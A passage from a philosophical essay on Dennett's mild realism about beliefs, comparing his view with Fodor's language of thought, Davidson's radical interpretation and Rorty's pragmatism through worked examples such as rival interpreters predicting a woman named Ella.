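Dennett seems right that we can't attribute beliefs one at a time. We can describe even the victim of knight forks as falling for a fork only if we already take her to know how knights move and to want to keep her pieces. But this doesn't make the figure of 87 per cent meaningless. Once someone has settled on bar code as the pattern in frame A, she can say that 25 per cent of the dots are out of place. In the same way, investigators who take people to be mostly rational could still find that people miss a certain kind of conclusion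 13 per cent of the time. A mild realist should be happy to agree with Fodor and Lepore that people's rationality would then be a fact about them, since it would be a real pattern with 13 per cent noise.

Fodor could also answer that the circle is only about how we find out what people believe, and that the symbols have their meanings whether or not anyone can read them. He would then need to say what gives them those meanings. In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Dennett described Fodor's proposal that a symbol gets its meaning from a causal link with some property in the world, and that its role in the mind contributes very little to that meaning.

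Fodor and Dennett disagreed, for example, about a frog that flicks its tongue at flies. Its brain state might represent a fly or just a little black thing. Dennett thought that we should choose the interpretation that makes best sense of the frog's needs and way of life, and that there was no further fact about what the state represented. On Fodor's view, as Dennett described it, all those considerations could favour one interpretation while the frog in fact believed something else. In 1985 Fodor had conceded that there was as yet "no adequate account" of how mental symbols get their meanings, so discovering symbols in the brain would establish only part of his realism.

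### Has anyone found the symbols?

In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum made a broad new case for a language of thought. They listed six properties it should have. Its symbols have separate parts, and a part stays the same when its role changes, as "John" does between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". The language also applies predicates to subjects, has logical operators such as "not" and "or", can express abstract contents, and can be used in many kinds of inference. They argued that these properties tend to occur together in object perception, in quick intuitive thinking by adults, and in reasoning by infants and animals.

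Some of the most striking evidence comes from babies. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) showed infants of 12 and 19 months two objects whose tops looked identical. A screen hid both, and then a cup scooped one up, leaving only its top visible. When the infants saw which object was still behind the screen, they could work out by elimination which one was in the cup. They looked longer if the cup then turned out to contain the wrong one, which suggests that they had drawn the conclusion before they could talk. But they may not have needed symbols for "or" and "not", because keeping track of two objects and two places might have been enough.

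Phillips (2024), in *A category theory perspective on the Language of Thought*, objects that the language of thought hypothesis assumes that symbols connect with representations in other formats, such as those of perception, without explaining how or why. He proposes a mathematical account of the connection, so he is criticizing the hypothesis as incomplete rather than false.

The evidence from the brain is more limited. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) finds three kinds of evidence for language-like representations. Brains show characteristic activity when people produce or understand speech. People are aware of talking to themselves silently, which also leaves traces in the brain. Language also influences how people think. The paper concludes that thoughts we can put into words have language-like representations in the brain, but that further evidence is hard to find,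 especially for the discrete, digital symbols of the classical theory.

This is less than Fodor needed, because he thought that a language of thought comes before any spoken language. Adults do talk silently to themselves in English, but that is no evidence for such a language. Their inner speech fits at least as well with Dennett's suggestion that words make thought precise.

Even researchers who find the hypothesis useful leave its main features open. *The Cross‐Linguistic Coordination of Overt Attention and Speech Production* (2026) lists unanswered questions, including whether the representations are symbols and whether they combine by logical or probabilistic rules. It also raises the possibility that perception, which is far older than language, organises events into structured units, such as who is doing what to whom.

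This work as a whole makes it fairly likely that several parts of the mind use representations whose parts can recombine. Support for that idea is stronger than it was in 1991, when Dennett complained that Fodor had gone beyond the evidence. But nobody has yet found a sentence in a belief box that means, for example, that the 6.15 train is late, and a representation that helps a baby keep track of a toy is very different from such a sentence.

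### What a code would change

If neuroscientists did find such sentences, and could match them one to one with people's beliefs, the pattern in people's behaviour would be just as real as it is now. Folk psychologists would go on making the same predictions. Similarly, bar code is a real pattern in a frame whether the computer started with clean bars or produced them by voting.

Dennett's further claim, that there is nothing deeper to beliefs than the pattern, would be hard to defend. Beliefs would look like illata, hidden things that we infer from what we observe. A woman might then behave exactly like someone who believes there is milk in the fridge, yet lack the symbol. Judging by what Fodor said about the queen, he could allow that the woman had the belief in a derivative sense. But he would have found a difference between her and other people that Dennett did not expect to matter.

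The present evidence suggests that the symbols are patchier than that. If so, Fodor may be right about some thoughts, but many of the beliefs we ordinarily attribute would have no corresponding sentence in the brain, and we would still need mild realism to account for them.

A mild realist can also claim that beliefs have causal powers before anyone finds a code in the brain. Dennett imagined a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to passers-by would affect the size of the crowd much more than changing its colour. He took this to show that what people believe has effects in the ordinary sense, which scientists test by varying one thing and watching another. Fodor's second condition seems to require more than this, because each passer-by must have a particular state that both has the content and does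 the causing. The experiment would not show whether such a state exists.

A code would matter most where two interpreters disagree about what someone believes. Dennett held that two conflicting interpretations might remain equally good for ever if Fodor's explanation of the pattern was wrong. If the woman's belief box contained a sentence, it could show which interpreter was right, provided that somebody could translate it without restarting the same disagreement.

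## Davidson: can two conflicting interpretations of one person both be right?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) did not think beliefs had to be sentences in the brain. Like Dennett, he held that interpreters work out people's beliefs from what they say and do, and that two interpretations can sometimes fit all the evidence equally well. Davidson found this no more worrying than being able to measure temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett thought the conflict between interpretations was more than a difference in units, so he is the milder realist of the two.

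### What does "gavagai" mean?

Both men took the idea from Quine, who imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Look, a rabbit". Once she has worked out his words for yes and no, she can test her guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" He says yes to a rabbit of a different colour and no to an owl.

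Suppose a colleague translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part". Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of one, so the man's answers support both translations. The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But she would first have to translate his word for "same", and her colleague could take it to mean "part of the same animal".

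Quine thought that a word's meaning depends entirely on what its speakers are disposed to say and do in observable circumstances. He concluded that if two translations fit all of those dispositions, no further fact could make either of them wrong, a thesis known as the indeterminacy of translation.

Davidson extended the problem from words to beliefs, and called the task radical interpretation. If the man says "Gavagai" when a hare runs past at dusk, he may have mistaken it for a rabbit, or his word might cover hares as well. The linguist can't tell what he believes without knowing what he means, and vice versa, so she has to work out both together from the sentences he accepts and the circumstances that lead him to accept them. Davidson thought she could do this only by assuming that the man is fairly rational and that his simplest beliefs are mostly about the things that cause them. Philosophers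 call this the principle of charity, though Davidson considered it a requirement for understanding anyone rather than a kindness.

Some indeterminacy remains even then. Davidson often called things green that other people called blue, always over the same range of shades. Perhaps he was wrong about the colours, or perhaps he used the two words slightly differently. An interpreter could choose either account and adjust the rest of her interpretation to fit, and there might be nothing to show which was correct.

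### Two scales for one temperature

In his 1989 lecture "What is Present to the Mind?", Davidson compared interpreting people to measuring things. Suppose the temperature at noon is 10 degrees Celsius on Monday, 20 on Tuesday and 25 on Wednesday. In Fahrenheit, the figures are 50, 68 and 77. The numbers differ, but on both scales the first rise is twice the second. Nobody concludes from this that temperatures are unreal, or that one set of figures must be wrong.

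People assign numbers to temperatures to keep track of how warm one day is compared with another, and Davidson thought that we use sentences to keep track of beliefs in much the same way. We can say that Sebastian believes that Naples is north of San Francisco even if he knows no English. We are using our own sentence to describe his belief, and it is useful because sentences support and contradict one another much as beliefs do. A different set of sentences might keep track of his beliefs equally well.

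In Davidson's most extreme example, an interpreter takes a man's word "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and his phrase "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The two changes cancel out, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is true in the same circumstances as on the usual interpretation. The interpreter only has to avoid mixing the two schemes, just as she shouldn't write down Monday's temperature in Celsius and Tuesday's in Fahrenheit without noting the units.

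Davidson holds that the facts about what someone thinks are whatever all good interpretations of that person have in common. *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents* (George 2004) quotes him as saying that, once Quine has cured us of the myth of meanings, we can ask "what is invariant".

### Brown, Jones and Ella

Dennett thought Davidson's analogy with temperature scales was flawed. Choosing Celsius or Fahrenheit never changes the prediction about whether a pond will freeze, but two interpretations of a person might lead to different predictions about what she will do.

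Dennett has Brown and Jones, who bet on dots in his earlier example, bet on what a woman called Ella will do. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but each simplifies her in his own way, so their predictions sometimes differ. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

Dennett gave no figures, but suppose that each man makes the same 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, with these results:

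| | Predictions | Brown right | Jones right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 900 | 850 | 850 |
| They disagree | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both men are right 90 per cent of the time, and each dismisses his 100 failures as noise. But they share only 50 of those failures. In each man's remaining 50, Ella did just what the other man expected. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, Jones can't improve by copying Brown, because he would gain 50 successes and lose 50.

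Suppose Ella does kill herself. Brown has won an important bet, but Dennett denied that this had to make Brown's interpretation the better one. Jones can blame his failed prediction on noise as legitimately as Brown could when he expected Ella to order the steak and she chose the lobster. But an interpreter can't always save his theory this way. If he has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then explain why she thought that, his interpretation is wrong.

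Dennett concluded that there could be two different real patterns in what Ella does, with no deeper fact to show which one gives her real beliefs. The choice would be "up to the observer", who would make it on practical grounds. Each pattern is still objective, because preferring Jones's interpretation doesn't change Brown's 90 per cent. But Dennett gave up Davidson's idea that Brown and Jones are both describing a single set of beliefs that Ella has.

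### One box, two machines

In a footnote, Dennett mentioned a parallel from his earlier book *Brainstorms*. Two people agree on exactly what a machine will do, but each describes it as a different Turing machine. Both say it makes occasional errors, but they disagree about which actions are the errors. Dennett thought the question of which Turing machine it really is "has no answer".

A simpler, imaginary device shows how this can happen. It is a box with twelve buttons, numbered 2 to 13, that lights up for 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 and stays dark for the rest. Brown says it tests for prime numbers and goes wrong at 9, while Jones says it tests for odd numbers and goes wrong at 2. Each description has one error in twelve, and pressing the buttons again won't help, because both men already know what every button does. Opening the box might help if they found a mechanism that tries dividing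 each number by smaller ones, but they might find only a list of twelve answers.

The box also suggests a reply to Dennett, which is that a tie between two descriptions doesn't rule out a third that is better than both. Someone could say that the box lights up for 2 and for all the odd numbers, which is correct every time.

### Would the tie last?

Dennett accepted that more evidence would often end up favouring Brown or Jones, but not that it always had to. More evidence would certainly show that many apparent ties are not ties. Suppose that Brown is right in 55 per cent of the cases where they disagree. After 100 disagreements he might be ahead by 55 to 45, but a fair coin does at least that well almost one time in five. After 1,000 disagreements he would probably be ahead by about 550 to 450, which a fair coin would match less than one time in a thousand. If they disagreed on one prediction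 in ten, that would take 10,000 predictions, and Ella might change her mind about many things in the meantime.

Dennett's argument doesn't need an exact tie that lasts forever, which would be a strange coincidence. If Brown were right 90.1 per cent of the time and Jones 89.9 per cent, it would be odd to say that this tiny lead showed what Ella really believes, especially if Jones's interpretation was simpler.

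Dennett accepted that a close enough examination of Ella's brain in the last seconds before she pulled the trigger would surely have favoured Brown, and that someone who had gone into enough detail earlier might have predicted this. But that person would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Neither Brown nor Jones could see such details at the level where they were working, and similar details would have favoured Jones just before each of his own successes. Dennett's reply seems right about ordinary signs of what a person is about to do. A sentence in Ella's belief box would be different, since it could bear on what she had believed all along.

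The suicide is harder to treat as noise than a wrong dot, because Ella killed herself on purpose, and people do things on purpose because of what they believe and want. Jones therefore has to admit that she had an intention he hadn't expected, at least at the end. He could say that she formed it suddenly, while Brown says she had had it for weeks. They would then agree about what she did and why, and disagree only about when she decided. There might be no fact about when she decided, but that claim is much less startling than the one Dennett started with.

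A third person who consulted both interpretations would still get only 900 predictions right, since she would have to guess whenever the two men disagreed, but she would know which of her predictions to trust. With the efficient code used earlier for the dot frames, recording where Brown goes wrong takes about 469 bits, as it does for Jones. The third person needs about 279 bits for the 900 cases where they agree and 100 bits for the rest, for a total of 379. She also has to state both interpretations, which may well take more than the 90 bits she saves. But she has to state them only once, and the saving grows as she makes more predictions, so in the long run she has the better pattern by Dennett's own criterion.

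This holds whatever the figures in the example. If two forecasters do equally well by this measure but sometimes give different odds, the average of their odds will always do better than either. Suppose Brown gives an event a 90 per cent chance, Jones gives it 10 per cent, and it happens. Recording it takes 0.15 bits with Brown's odds and 3.32 with Jones's, or 1.74 on average. With the average of their odds, 50 per cent, it takes 1 bit.

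So if two conflicting interpretations predict Ella equally well, it must be possible to predict her better than either does. Dennett could reply that the average of two interpretations needn't be an interpretation, because there may be no single set of beliefs and desires that would lead a rational person to act as the average predicts. But sometimes there will be such a set. If Brown and Jones both predict Ella well except on certain subjects, she may be undecided about those subjects.

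### Does a tie show that there is no fact?

Davidson answered Dennett in "Indeterminism and Antirealism", where he called prediction "something of a red herring". To predict what someone will do from their beliefs and desires, we also need to know how strong these are and have a theory of how they lead to action. Davidson thought that psychology had no strict laws, so two people could agree about everything in Ella's mind and still expect her to act differently. Different bets therefore don't prove that Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs to her.

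That is true, but Dennett had stipulated that their attributions differ. The different bets matter because they show that the attributions differ in more than notation. Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit, and either account of Davidson's blues and greens predicts that he will say "green", but no conversion turns "Ella intends to kill herself" into "Ella has no such intention".

Davidson could also have replied with his distinction between indeterminacy and the underdetermination of theories by evidence. Two theories are underdetermined if they fit all the evidence but contradict each other. Indeterminate interpretations don't contradict each other, just as a weight in pounds doesn't contradict the same weight in kilograms. Brown and Jones contradict each other, so by Davidson's standards they are ordinary rivals and at least one of them is mistaken about Ella. *Measuring the Mental*,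 a defence of the analogy with measurement, also warns against confusing the two ideas. It concludes that the indeterminacy of meaning comes largely from indeterminacy in what counts as rational, which may help Dennett. If it is unclear what the rational thing for Ella to do would be, Brown and Jones can both treat her as rational and still expect her to do different things.

Dennett needs a further premise to get from a tie between two interpretations to the conclusion that no fact settles which is right. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, sets out the corresponding step in Quine and Davidson's argument about words. They show that people's use of language fits many different assignments of reference, but it follows that reference is indeterminate only given their further belief that use alone determines it. In Ella's case, the premise would be that all it takes to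 have a belief is for it to be part of a successful strategy for predicting you. Dennett accepted something very like this from 1971 onwards, so he was entitled to his conclusion, but the tie gives people who reject the premise no reason to agree with him.

Davidson himself had reason to reject it, because he thought that what someone believes depends partly on what caused the belief, including how she learned her words. Ella's past might therefore support Brown's interpretation even if her future behaviour never did.

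Jonathan Bennett accepted Dennett's conclusion but thought interpreters had more to go on than Dennett allowed. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, a reply to *The Intentional Stance*, Bennett (1993) agreed that if no evidence could settle whether an animal believes one thing or another, there is no hidden fact about it. But he wanted a stricter test than predictive success. We should say an animal is trying to get food only if no simpler description, such as responding to one chemical in the water, fits all the actions involved. The same test can help decide between two interpretations. Suppose a monkey gives an alarm call and the others climb trees. It may want them to believe there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb. If it also calls when the others could use the warning in some other way, only the first interpretation explains all the calls.

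Brown and Jones could apply this test to Ella by asking whose account of her beliefs and desires connects more of what she does, instead of counting successes. This might favor one account even if their scores were the same, but it might not.

So two conflicting interpretations can both be good, in that each describes a real pattern with 10 per cent noise, but they can't both be right about whether Ella intends to kill herself. If nothing decides between them, Dennett should say that neither is right on that point, because there is no fact about it. This would not cast doubt on the many beliefs that both interpretations attribute to her.

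### How much does a belief report leave out?

People can also describe a belief differently without disagreeing. Brons (2019) develops Dennett's analogy this way in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, starting with two kinds of noise. Interference on a telephone line spoils a signal that was originally clean, whereas the hiss on a sound recording was there from the beginning. Brons argues that Dennett needs the second kind, since asking whether the bar code pattern is really in a frame would have little point if a clean version had to come first.

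In Brons's example, Hanako believes that John drives a Toyota. The Toyota she has in mind is green, with a long scratch on one door and stains on the floor from the day his driving made her sick. Someone who reports only that she believes John drives a Toyota treats these details as noise, but they are part of what she believes. A report therefore describes a belief without giving its full content, and the correct description depends on the context. Likewise, saying that Stuttgart is 500 kilometres from Paris is correct when working out how much fuel a plane needs, but wrong when planning to drive, because the road is about 620 kilometres long.

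Brons supports this with brain research, including a 2012 review which concluded that concepts depend on a person's experience and are spread over the areas for perception and movement. That makes it more plausible that no sentence captures everything in a belief. It also fits Davidson's view rather well, since one rich state of mind could make many different reports true. But it doesn't cover Dennett's hardest case. "John drives a green Toyota" implies "John drives a Toyota", whereas Brown's and Jones's claims about Ella's intentions are not more and less detailed versions of the same thing.

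### Patterns in what?

Davidson also doubted that a belief could be a pattern. He argued that patterns are abstract and so have no effects, whereas beliefs do. He preferred to say that a person *has* a pattern, as a table has a shape. If having a certain belief is having a certain pattern, and people really have such patterns, he saw no reason to consider beliefs less than fully real. Dennett could accept most of this. He too thought that beliefs have effects, and he never said that the patterns were less than real. His realism is milder only because he allowed that a person might have two conflicting patterns of this kind.

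Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, compared Davidson with Dennett and was satisfied with neither. On Engel's reading, Davidson's patterns are more realistic than Dennett's, because different interpretations measure the same thing and what they have in common is a definite fact. Engel also thinks Dennett's patterns are real but unstable. One interpreter may say that Raoul believes rutabagas are fruit and another that he believes they are vegetables, and there may be no fact that settles who is right.

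Engel's main complaint applies to both Davidson and Dennett. If the patterns in people's beliefs correspond to something physical, there should be an explanation of how. A telephone, for example, turns an electric current into sound according to a law. If similar laws connected brains and beliefs, beliefs could apparently be reduced to physical states, which both philosophers denied. Without such laws, Engel thought, the match between brains and beliefs looked like a coincidence. He compared it to occasionalism, the doctrine that God coordinates mind and body.

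The chess player in the Game of Life suggests a third possibility. No law links wanting to take the queen to a particular arrangement of gliders, since another program could play the same game with quite different arrangements. Yet someone who understood this program could explain, without appealing to coincidence, why its gliders produce the moves that a player who wanted the queen would make. The same may be true of people, but nobody can yet give that kind of explanation for Ella.

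## Rorty: is the success of belief talk anything more than agreement among its users?

Davidson and Dennett both assumed that there is something about Ella for an interpreter to get right. According to Dennett, the American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007) did not share this assumption and thought the pattern was "only in the eyes of the beholders".

Rorty thought of himself as Dennett's ally. In *Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (1982), he called Dennett's *Brainstorms* the culmination of thirty years of good work and defended it against the philosopher John Searle, who had objected that the difference between things with minds and things without "cannot be just in the eye of the beholder". Otherwise, Searle argued, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. Rorty replied that the word "cognitive" applies to whatever psychologists' best account of cognition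 leads them to call cognitive. That standard limits what an observer can call cognitive. A forecaster who credited a hurricane with a wish to reach Florida would make worse predictions than one who measured the air pressure, so nobody's best account would include the wish.

Dennett's phrase therefore makes Rorty's view sound more arbitrary than it was. Rorty reached that view by way of an earlier and blunter one.

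### Demons, tables and pains

In *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965), Rorty argued that science might one day give people good reason to say that sensations such as pains do not exist. He imagined a tribe who believe that a different demon causes each illness. After eating sacred mushrooms, their witch-doctors can see a fat red demon beside anyone with pneumonia and a blue one with a long nose beside anyone with epilepsy. They have discovered that the fat red demon dislikes a certain mould, which they give to pneumonia patients.

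Visitors who know about germs will say that there are no demons. A clever witch-doctor could answer that they have only shown that demons and germs always occur together. Rorty thought the visitors could then argue only that medicine is simpler without demons. Anyone who still believes in demons has to explain why only witch-doctors can see them, and why germs can't cause diseases on their own. People might stop talking about pains for the same reason. If brain science could explain everything that pains now explain, a patient could say "My C-fibres are firing" (C-fibres are a kind of nerve fibre) instead of "I'm in pain", and nobody would be less able to describe or predict anything.

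But physicists can describe a table as a cloud of molecules, and nobody concludes that there are no tables. Rorty thought the difference between tables and demons was purely practical. People could in principle stop talking about tables, but it would be very inconvenient, whereas they can easily do without talk of demons. He expected them to go on talking about pains because stopping would also be inconvenient. So even in 1965 he made what exists depend partly on which words it is convenient to keep.

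Rorty's critics objected that people can be wrong about their nerves but not about whether they are in pain. In reply, Rorty imagined a man called Jones, living when brain science is far advanced. Jones burns himself and winces, and an instrument detects the brain process that always accompanies pain, but he sincerely says that he feels none. Either he has misjudged his own sensation or he has never properly learned the word "pain", and Rorty thought no test could show which. In practice other people would overrule him. Rorty wrote that people keep their authority about their own sensations only if they show "a decent respect for the opinions of mankind".

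Rorty restricted this argument to sensations. He said in a footnote that thoughts would raise separate problems about meaning. So even at his most eliminative, he did not argue, as Churchland later did, that there are no beliefs.

### Giving up the question

By *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Rorty had changed his mind. In that book he imagined the Antipodeans, people on a distant planet who report the state of their nerves where we would report a pain. Some philosophers would say that pains have turned out to be nerve firings, and others that pains never existed. In a passage that *After Metaphysics* quotes, Rorty calls both theories awkward attempts to put our natural reaction to the Antipodeans into philosophical jargon, and says they "should both be abandoned". In 1982 he counted some of his own papers from 1965 to 1971 among the failed attempts to say what mental states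 are.

Rorty now thought that mental states have no nature for anyone to discover. He called the idea of the mind a blur, like two intricate designs traced on top of each other. One design is the distinction between things that know and things that don't, and the other is between things that matter morally and things that don't. On his view, a mental state is simply the sort of state that psychologists study, and they happen to study both pains and beliefs, just as one might define legal responsibility as the sort of responsibility that courts are willing to judge.

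Rorty also thought the contrast between appearance and reality was a misleading way to describe the difference between a vocabulary that doesn't help people get what they want and one that does. On this account, Galileo found a much more useful way to talk about moving things, and there is no further question of whether he found the real nature of motion.

The label "instrumentalism" fits Rorty's view badly, though some critics use it. Instrumentalists contrast talk of beliefs with talk of things that are really there, such as brain cells, and Rorty rejected that contrast. He wrote in a footnote that he was not denying that science can find out what is really there, but he took "really there" to mean only "what we find it most useful to talk about", for tables and electrons alike. In one way he gave beliefs a higher standing than Dennett did, since he gave them the same standing as electrons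 for as long as people find it useful to talk about both.

Maraguat (2010), in *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, thinks that Dennett should have put beliefs and physical things on the same level too. Dennett imagined Martians who can predict every movement involved in placing an order for shares. He argued that they would miss something objective if they didn't see that many other movements of fingers and lips would have placed the same order. Maraguat replies that, in chemistry too, someone who followed every atom in an oxidation reaction would miss something if she didn't see that many other movements of atoms would have amounted to the same reaction.

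Maraguat admits that this may look like instrumentalism about everything, as if chemical elements, like beliefs, were useful fictions. Rorty would say that "fiction" means nothing here, since nothing is left to contrast it with. Dennett wanted to keep a contrast, and he used a nautical chart to argue for it.

### The chart and the horoscope

Dennett answered Rorty without a general theory of truth, having already set such questions aside by adopting Fine's natural ontological attitude. He argued that even someone who takes this attitude must accept that people sometimes explain success by correspondence, meaning the match between a representation and what it represents. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart accurately shows Maine's hazards, markers, depths and coastline.

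Dennett asked why people get on better with one another by using folk psychology than they would by using astrology. One answer is that folk psychology accurately represents something about people and astrology does not. He supposed Rorty might instead call the success of folk psychology "a mutual agreement", which its users keep up by egging one another on. But astrologers encourage one another too, and having far more users only makes folk psychology more popular. Dennett thought the important difference was that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see, "but only by selling the patterns to others".

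This is a good joke, but hardly anyone gets rich by betting on folk psychology either, because bookmakers use it too. Suppose a bookmaker uses neither folk psychology nor astrology. On an average evening 50 of a town's 10,000 adults are on the station platform at 6.15, so he offers 199 to 1 against any particular person being there. Once a week for 100 weeks, a woman bets £1 on somebody who has promised to meet that train. If 90 of them turn up, she collects £18,000 on £100 of bets. An astrologer bets £1 each week on somebody whose horoscope predicts a journey. Such people are no more likely than anyone else to be there, so he wins about once in 200 bets and on average just gets his money back.

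### What does "because it corresponds" add?

Rorty had in effect answered the argument from the chart nine years before Dennett published it. In *Consequences of Pragmatism*, Rorty (1982) said that modern science "just plain enables us to cope", and denied that it does so because it corresponds to reality. He thought that "true sentences work because they correspond to the way things are" was no more illuminating than "it is right because it fulfils the Moral Law". He called both remarks empty compliments, harmless until a philosopher tries to turn them into a theory. His evidence was that several hundred years of effort had failed to make interesting sense of correspondence.

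This is a fair reply to the general slogan, but it is weaker against the chart. "The chart works because it shows the ledge where the ledge is" tells a sailor more than "the chart works" does. She can infer that if the printer had put the ledge half a mile too far east, she might hit it, though the rest of the chart would still be reliable. She can also infer that an old chart is most likely to mislead her where the sandbanks have shifted since the survey. So matching particular marks to particular rocks explains where a chart will fail as well as why it mostly succeeds.

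Rorty could accept all this. He wrote that explaining why a sentence is useful is "a parochial matter" of comparing it with alternatives, a job for physicists or poets rather than experts on how language relates to the world. A surveyor who checks two charts against fresh soundings is making such a comparison. Dennett appealed only to ordinary explanations of this kind, so he and Rorty seem hardly to disagree about charts.

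However, Tartaglia argues in an essay named after Rorty's book, *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, that Rorty undermines his own strategy by denying objective truth on the grounds that the world can be endlessly redescribed. This denial makes it awkward for Rorty to argue from history, since a philosopher who favors the correspondence theory of truth could redescribe several hundred years of failure as slow progress.

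Rorty's objection is stronger for beliefs than for charts. A surveyor can measure the depth of the water without trusting the chart. On Dennett's view, we can't independently check what someone believes in this way, because only the success of the intentional stance confirms that a friend believes her train arrives at 6.15. So it is nearly circular to explain why we predict her well by saying that we are right about her beliefs.

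Dennett's criterion for real patterns gives him a better answer. We can record where the friend was every evening without mentioning beliefs. Whether describing her in terms of beliefs and desires makes that record shorter is a matter of arithmetic, and the answer could have been no, as it is for bar code in a frame with 50 per cent noise. So the claim that folk psychology works because there is a pattern in what people do is informative. The explanation is thin, though, because it rules out luck and mere agreement among users without saying what produces the pattern.

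### Can a pragmatist tell the two apart?

A pragmatist might point out that betting is one of our practices, and that we decided what counts as winning. Dennett conceded something like this in *Back from the Drawing Board*. The biologist Richard Dawkins had written that scientific ideas spread because they are testable, precise and well supported. Dennett imagined Rorty asking how he knew these were virtues. Dennett agreed with Rorty that there is no neutral standpoint from which to prove this to a mullah or a nun, but added that we may still judge ideas by our own standards.

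However, people who agree on a test haven't thereby settled its result. The people of the town can agree that someone counts as present if she is on the platform when the train stops, but they can't put her there by agreeing that she is. Astrologers could accept the same rules and they would still only break even. A pragmatist can therefore say, without mentioning correspondence, that folk psychology is useful and astrology useless to anyone who wants to know who will be on the platform. (Astrology may be better for starting conversations.)

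Rorty said that we need some vocabularies for predicting and controlling ourselves, and others for deciding what to do and what meaning our lives shall have. He therefore had no reason to ignore folk psychology's record of successful predictions, although Dennett accused him of doing so. Dennett also said that Rorty "might hold" that users of folk psychology merely egg one another on, but Rorty's view did not require that theory.

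A more plausible theory is that people make one another predictable. The friend goes to the station partly because she said she would and knows that others will hold her to it. To that extent, folk psychology does owe its success to its users. But a pattern can be real even if people created it. If everyone born under Leo bought red shoes in August because a newspaper had told them to, the astrologer's pattern would be real by Dennett's criterion, because she could make money by betting on who would buy them.

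Rorty faces a harder question when agreement and usefulness conflict, because he appealed to both. He explained "really there" in terms of usefulness, but he also held that we know what a thing is when we know which inferences about it people generally accept. Maraguat describes a hypothetical case from Dennett's "The Case for Rorts" (2000), in which neuroscience replaces folk psychology as the accepted way to predict behaviour, even though its predictions are worse than those based on what people say about themselves. Dennett thought this would be a change for the worse.

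Suppose everybody in a community accepts a change in how they talk about beliefs, and the new way of talking is less useful. If Rorty judges success by agreement, he can't say that anything has gone wrong, because everybody has accepted the change. He can say so if he judges it by usefulness, but then he has to allow that a whole community may be mistaken about how useful its way of talking is. Usefulness is the much more sensible standard, and a pragmatist who adopts it has accepted most of what a mild realist wants.

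### The gold in Fort Knox

In an essay for *Dennett and His Critics* (1993), reprinted as *Daniel Dennett on Intrinsicality* (1998), Rorty urged Dennett to be more radical. The essay begins by asking when we have to explain a thing and when we need only explain why people believe in it. The Copernicans, for example, didn't have to explain the sun's motion, only why people thought it moved. Rorty thought Dennett could reasonably explain why seeing pink seems to involve more than thinking that one sees it, without accepting that it does.

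Folk psychology's success cannot be dismissed without an explanation. Astronomers who believed that the sun moved could predict when it would rise, and the Copernicans had to explain why those predictions came true. They did so by appealing to the Earth's rotation. Likewise, someone who thinks there is no pattern in what people do still has to explain why a friend so often turns up when we expect her.

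Rorty also wanted Dennett to give up the distinction between real objects and intentional objects, the things people think about, whether or not they exist. He said that once philosophers stopped separating the world from the conceptual schemes people apply to it, they would "just call them 'objects' *tout court*".

Dennett replied with the example of Belgium's gold reserve, much of which, he wrote, was in Fort Knox. The gold's role in the world economy depends on people believing that it is there. If someone secretly moved it and nobody found out, the reserve everyone believed in would go on stabilising the economy, while the actual gold might be scattered. Dennett thought we would still need some way to distinguish that reserve from the actual gold.

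He admitted that we could do this in a roundabout way, without bringing back the old metaphysical division. Rorty could just say that there is no gold in the vault, although people believe there is. So the example shows that everyone needs to distinguish what people believe in from what exists, but it doesn't show that there are two kinds of object.

The gold is also a good example of a success that rests on agreement. People can rely on it for decades even if it isn't there, provided nobody asks to take it out. By contrast, people test their predictions about one another every day. If most of the friends they went to meet didn't turn up, they would soon notice that their predictions were failing, however much they encouraged one another.

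### Oswald and Ruby

Dennett's other example is more difficult for Rorty. In 1963, nightclub owner Jack Ruby shot Lee Harvey Oswald dead two days after police arrested Oswald for killing President Kennedy. Dennett insisted that there is a fact about whether the two men were "in cahoots", even if nobody can ever discover it, and denied that it was just a matter of which story appeals to which audience.

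Rorty treated Dennett's work on consciousness as part of a wider attack on the idea that inquiry gets behind appearances. Dennett did not want to generalise so far. He argued that, over very short periods, there may be no fact about whether the brain altered an experience before the person had it or altered her memory of it immediately afterwards. But he thought this was true only in the "ultra-close quarters of the brain", and described himself as quite conservative about everything else that scientists and historians investigate.

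If all the evidence about Oswald and Ruby has disappeared, it is hard to see how the truth about them could depend on what we find it useful to say. Rorty might answer that it is useful to talk about the past as settled, even if no one can find out what happened, because otherwise detectives would give up too soon. He could then agree with Dennett that there is a fact about the two men, but he would base this on the benefits of talking this way rather than, like Dennett, on what Oswald and Ruby did.

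The example is awkward for Dennett too. Conspirators share an intention, so he was asserting an undiscoverable fact about what two men intended, only two years after arguing that there might be no fact about whether Ella intended to kill herself. The two claims are consistent if Oswald and Ruby's case is an ordinary one. If they conspired, they presumably met or exchanged messages, so the pattern was there in what they did, even if the evidence has since been lost. But rival interpretations of Ella might fit equally well however much of her behaviour the interpreters saw.

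But suppose Ruby had only dropped a hint, which Oswald half understood. Even a complete film of their conversation might then fit two interpretations equally well, and Dennett would have to say there was no fact about whether they were conspiring.

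## Churchland: will neuroscience replace beliefs?

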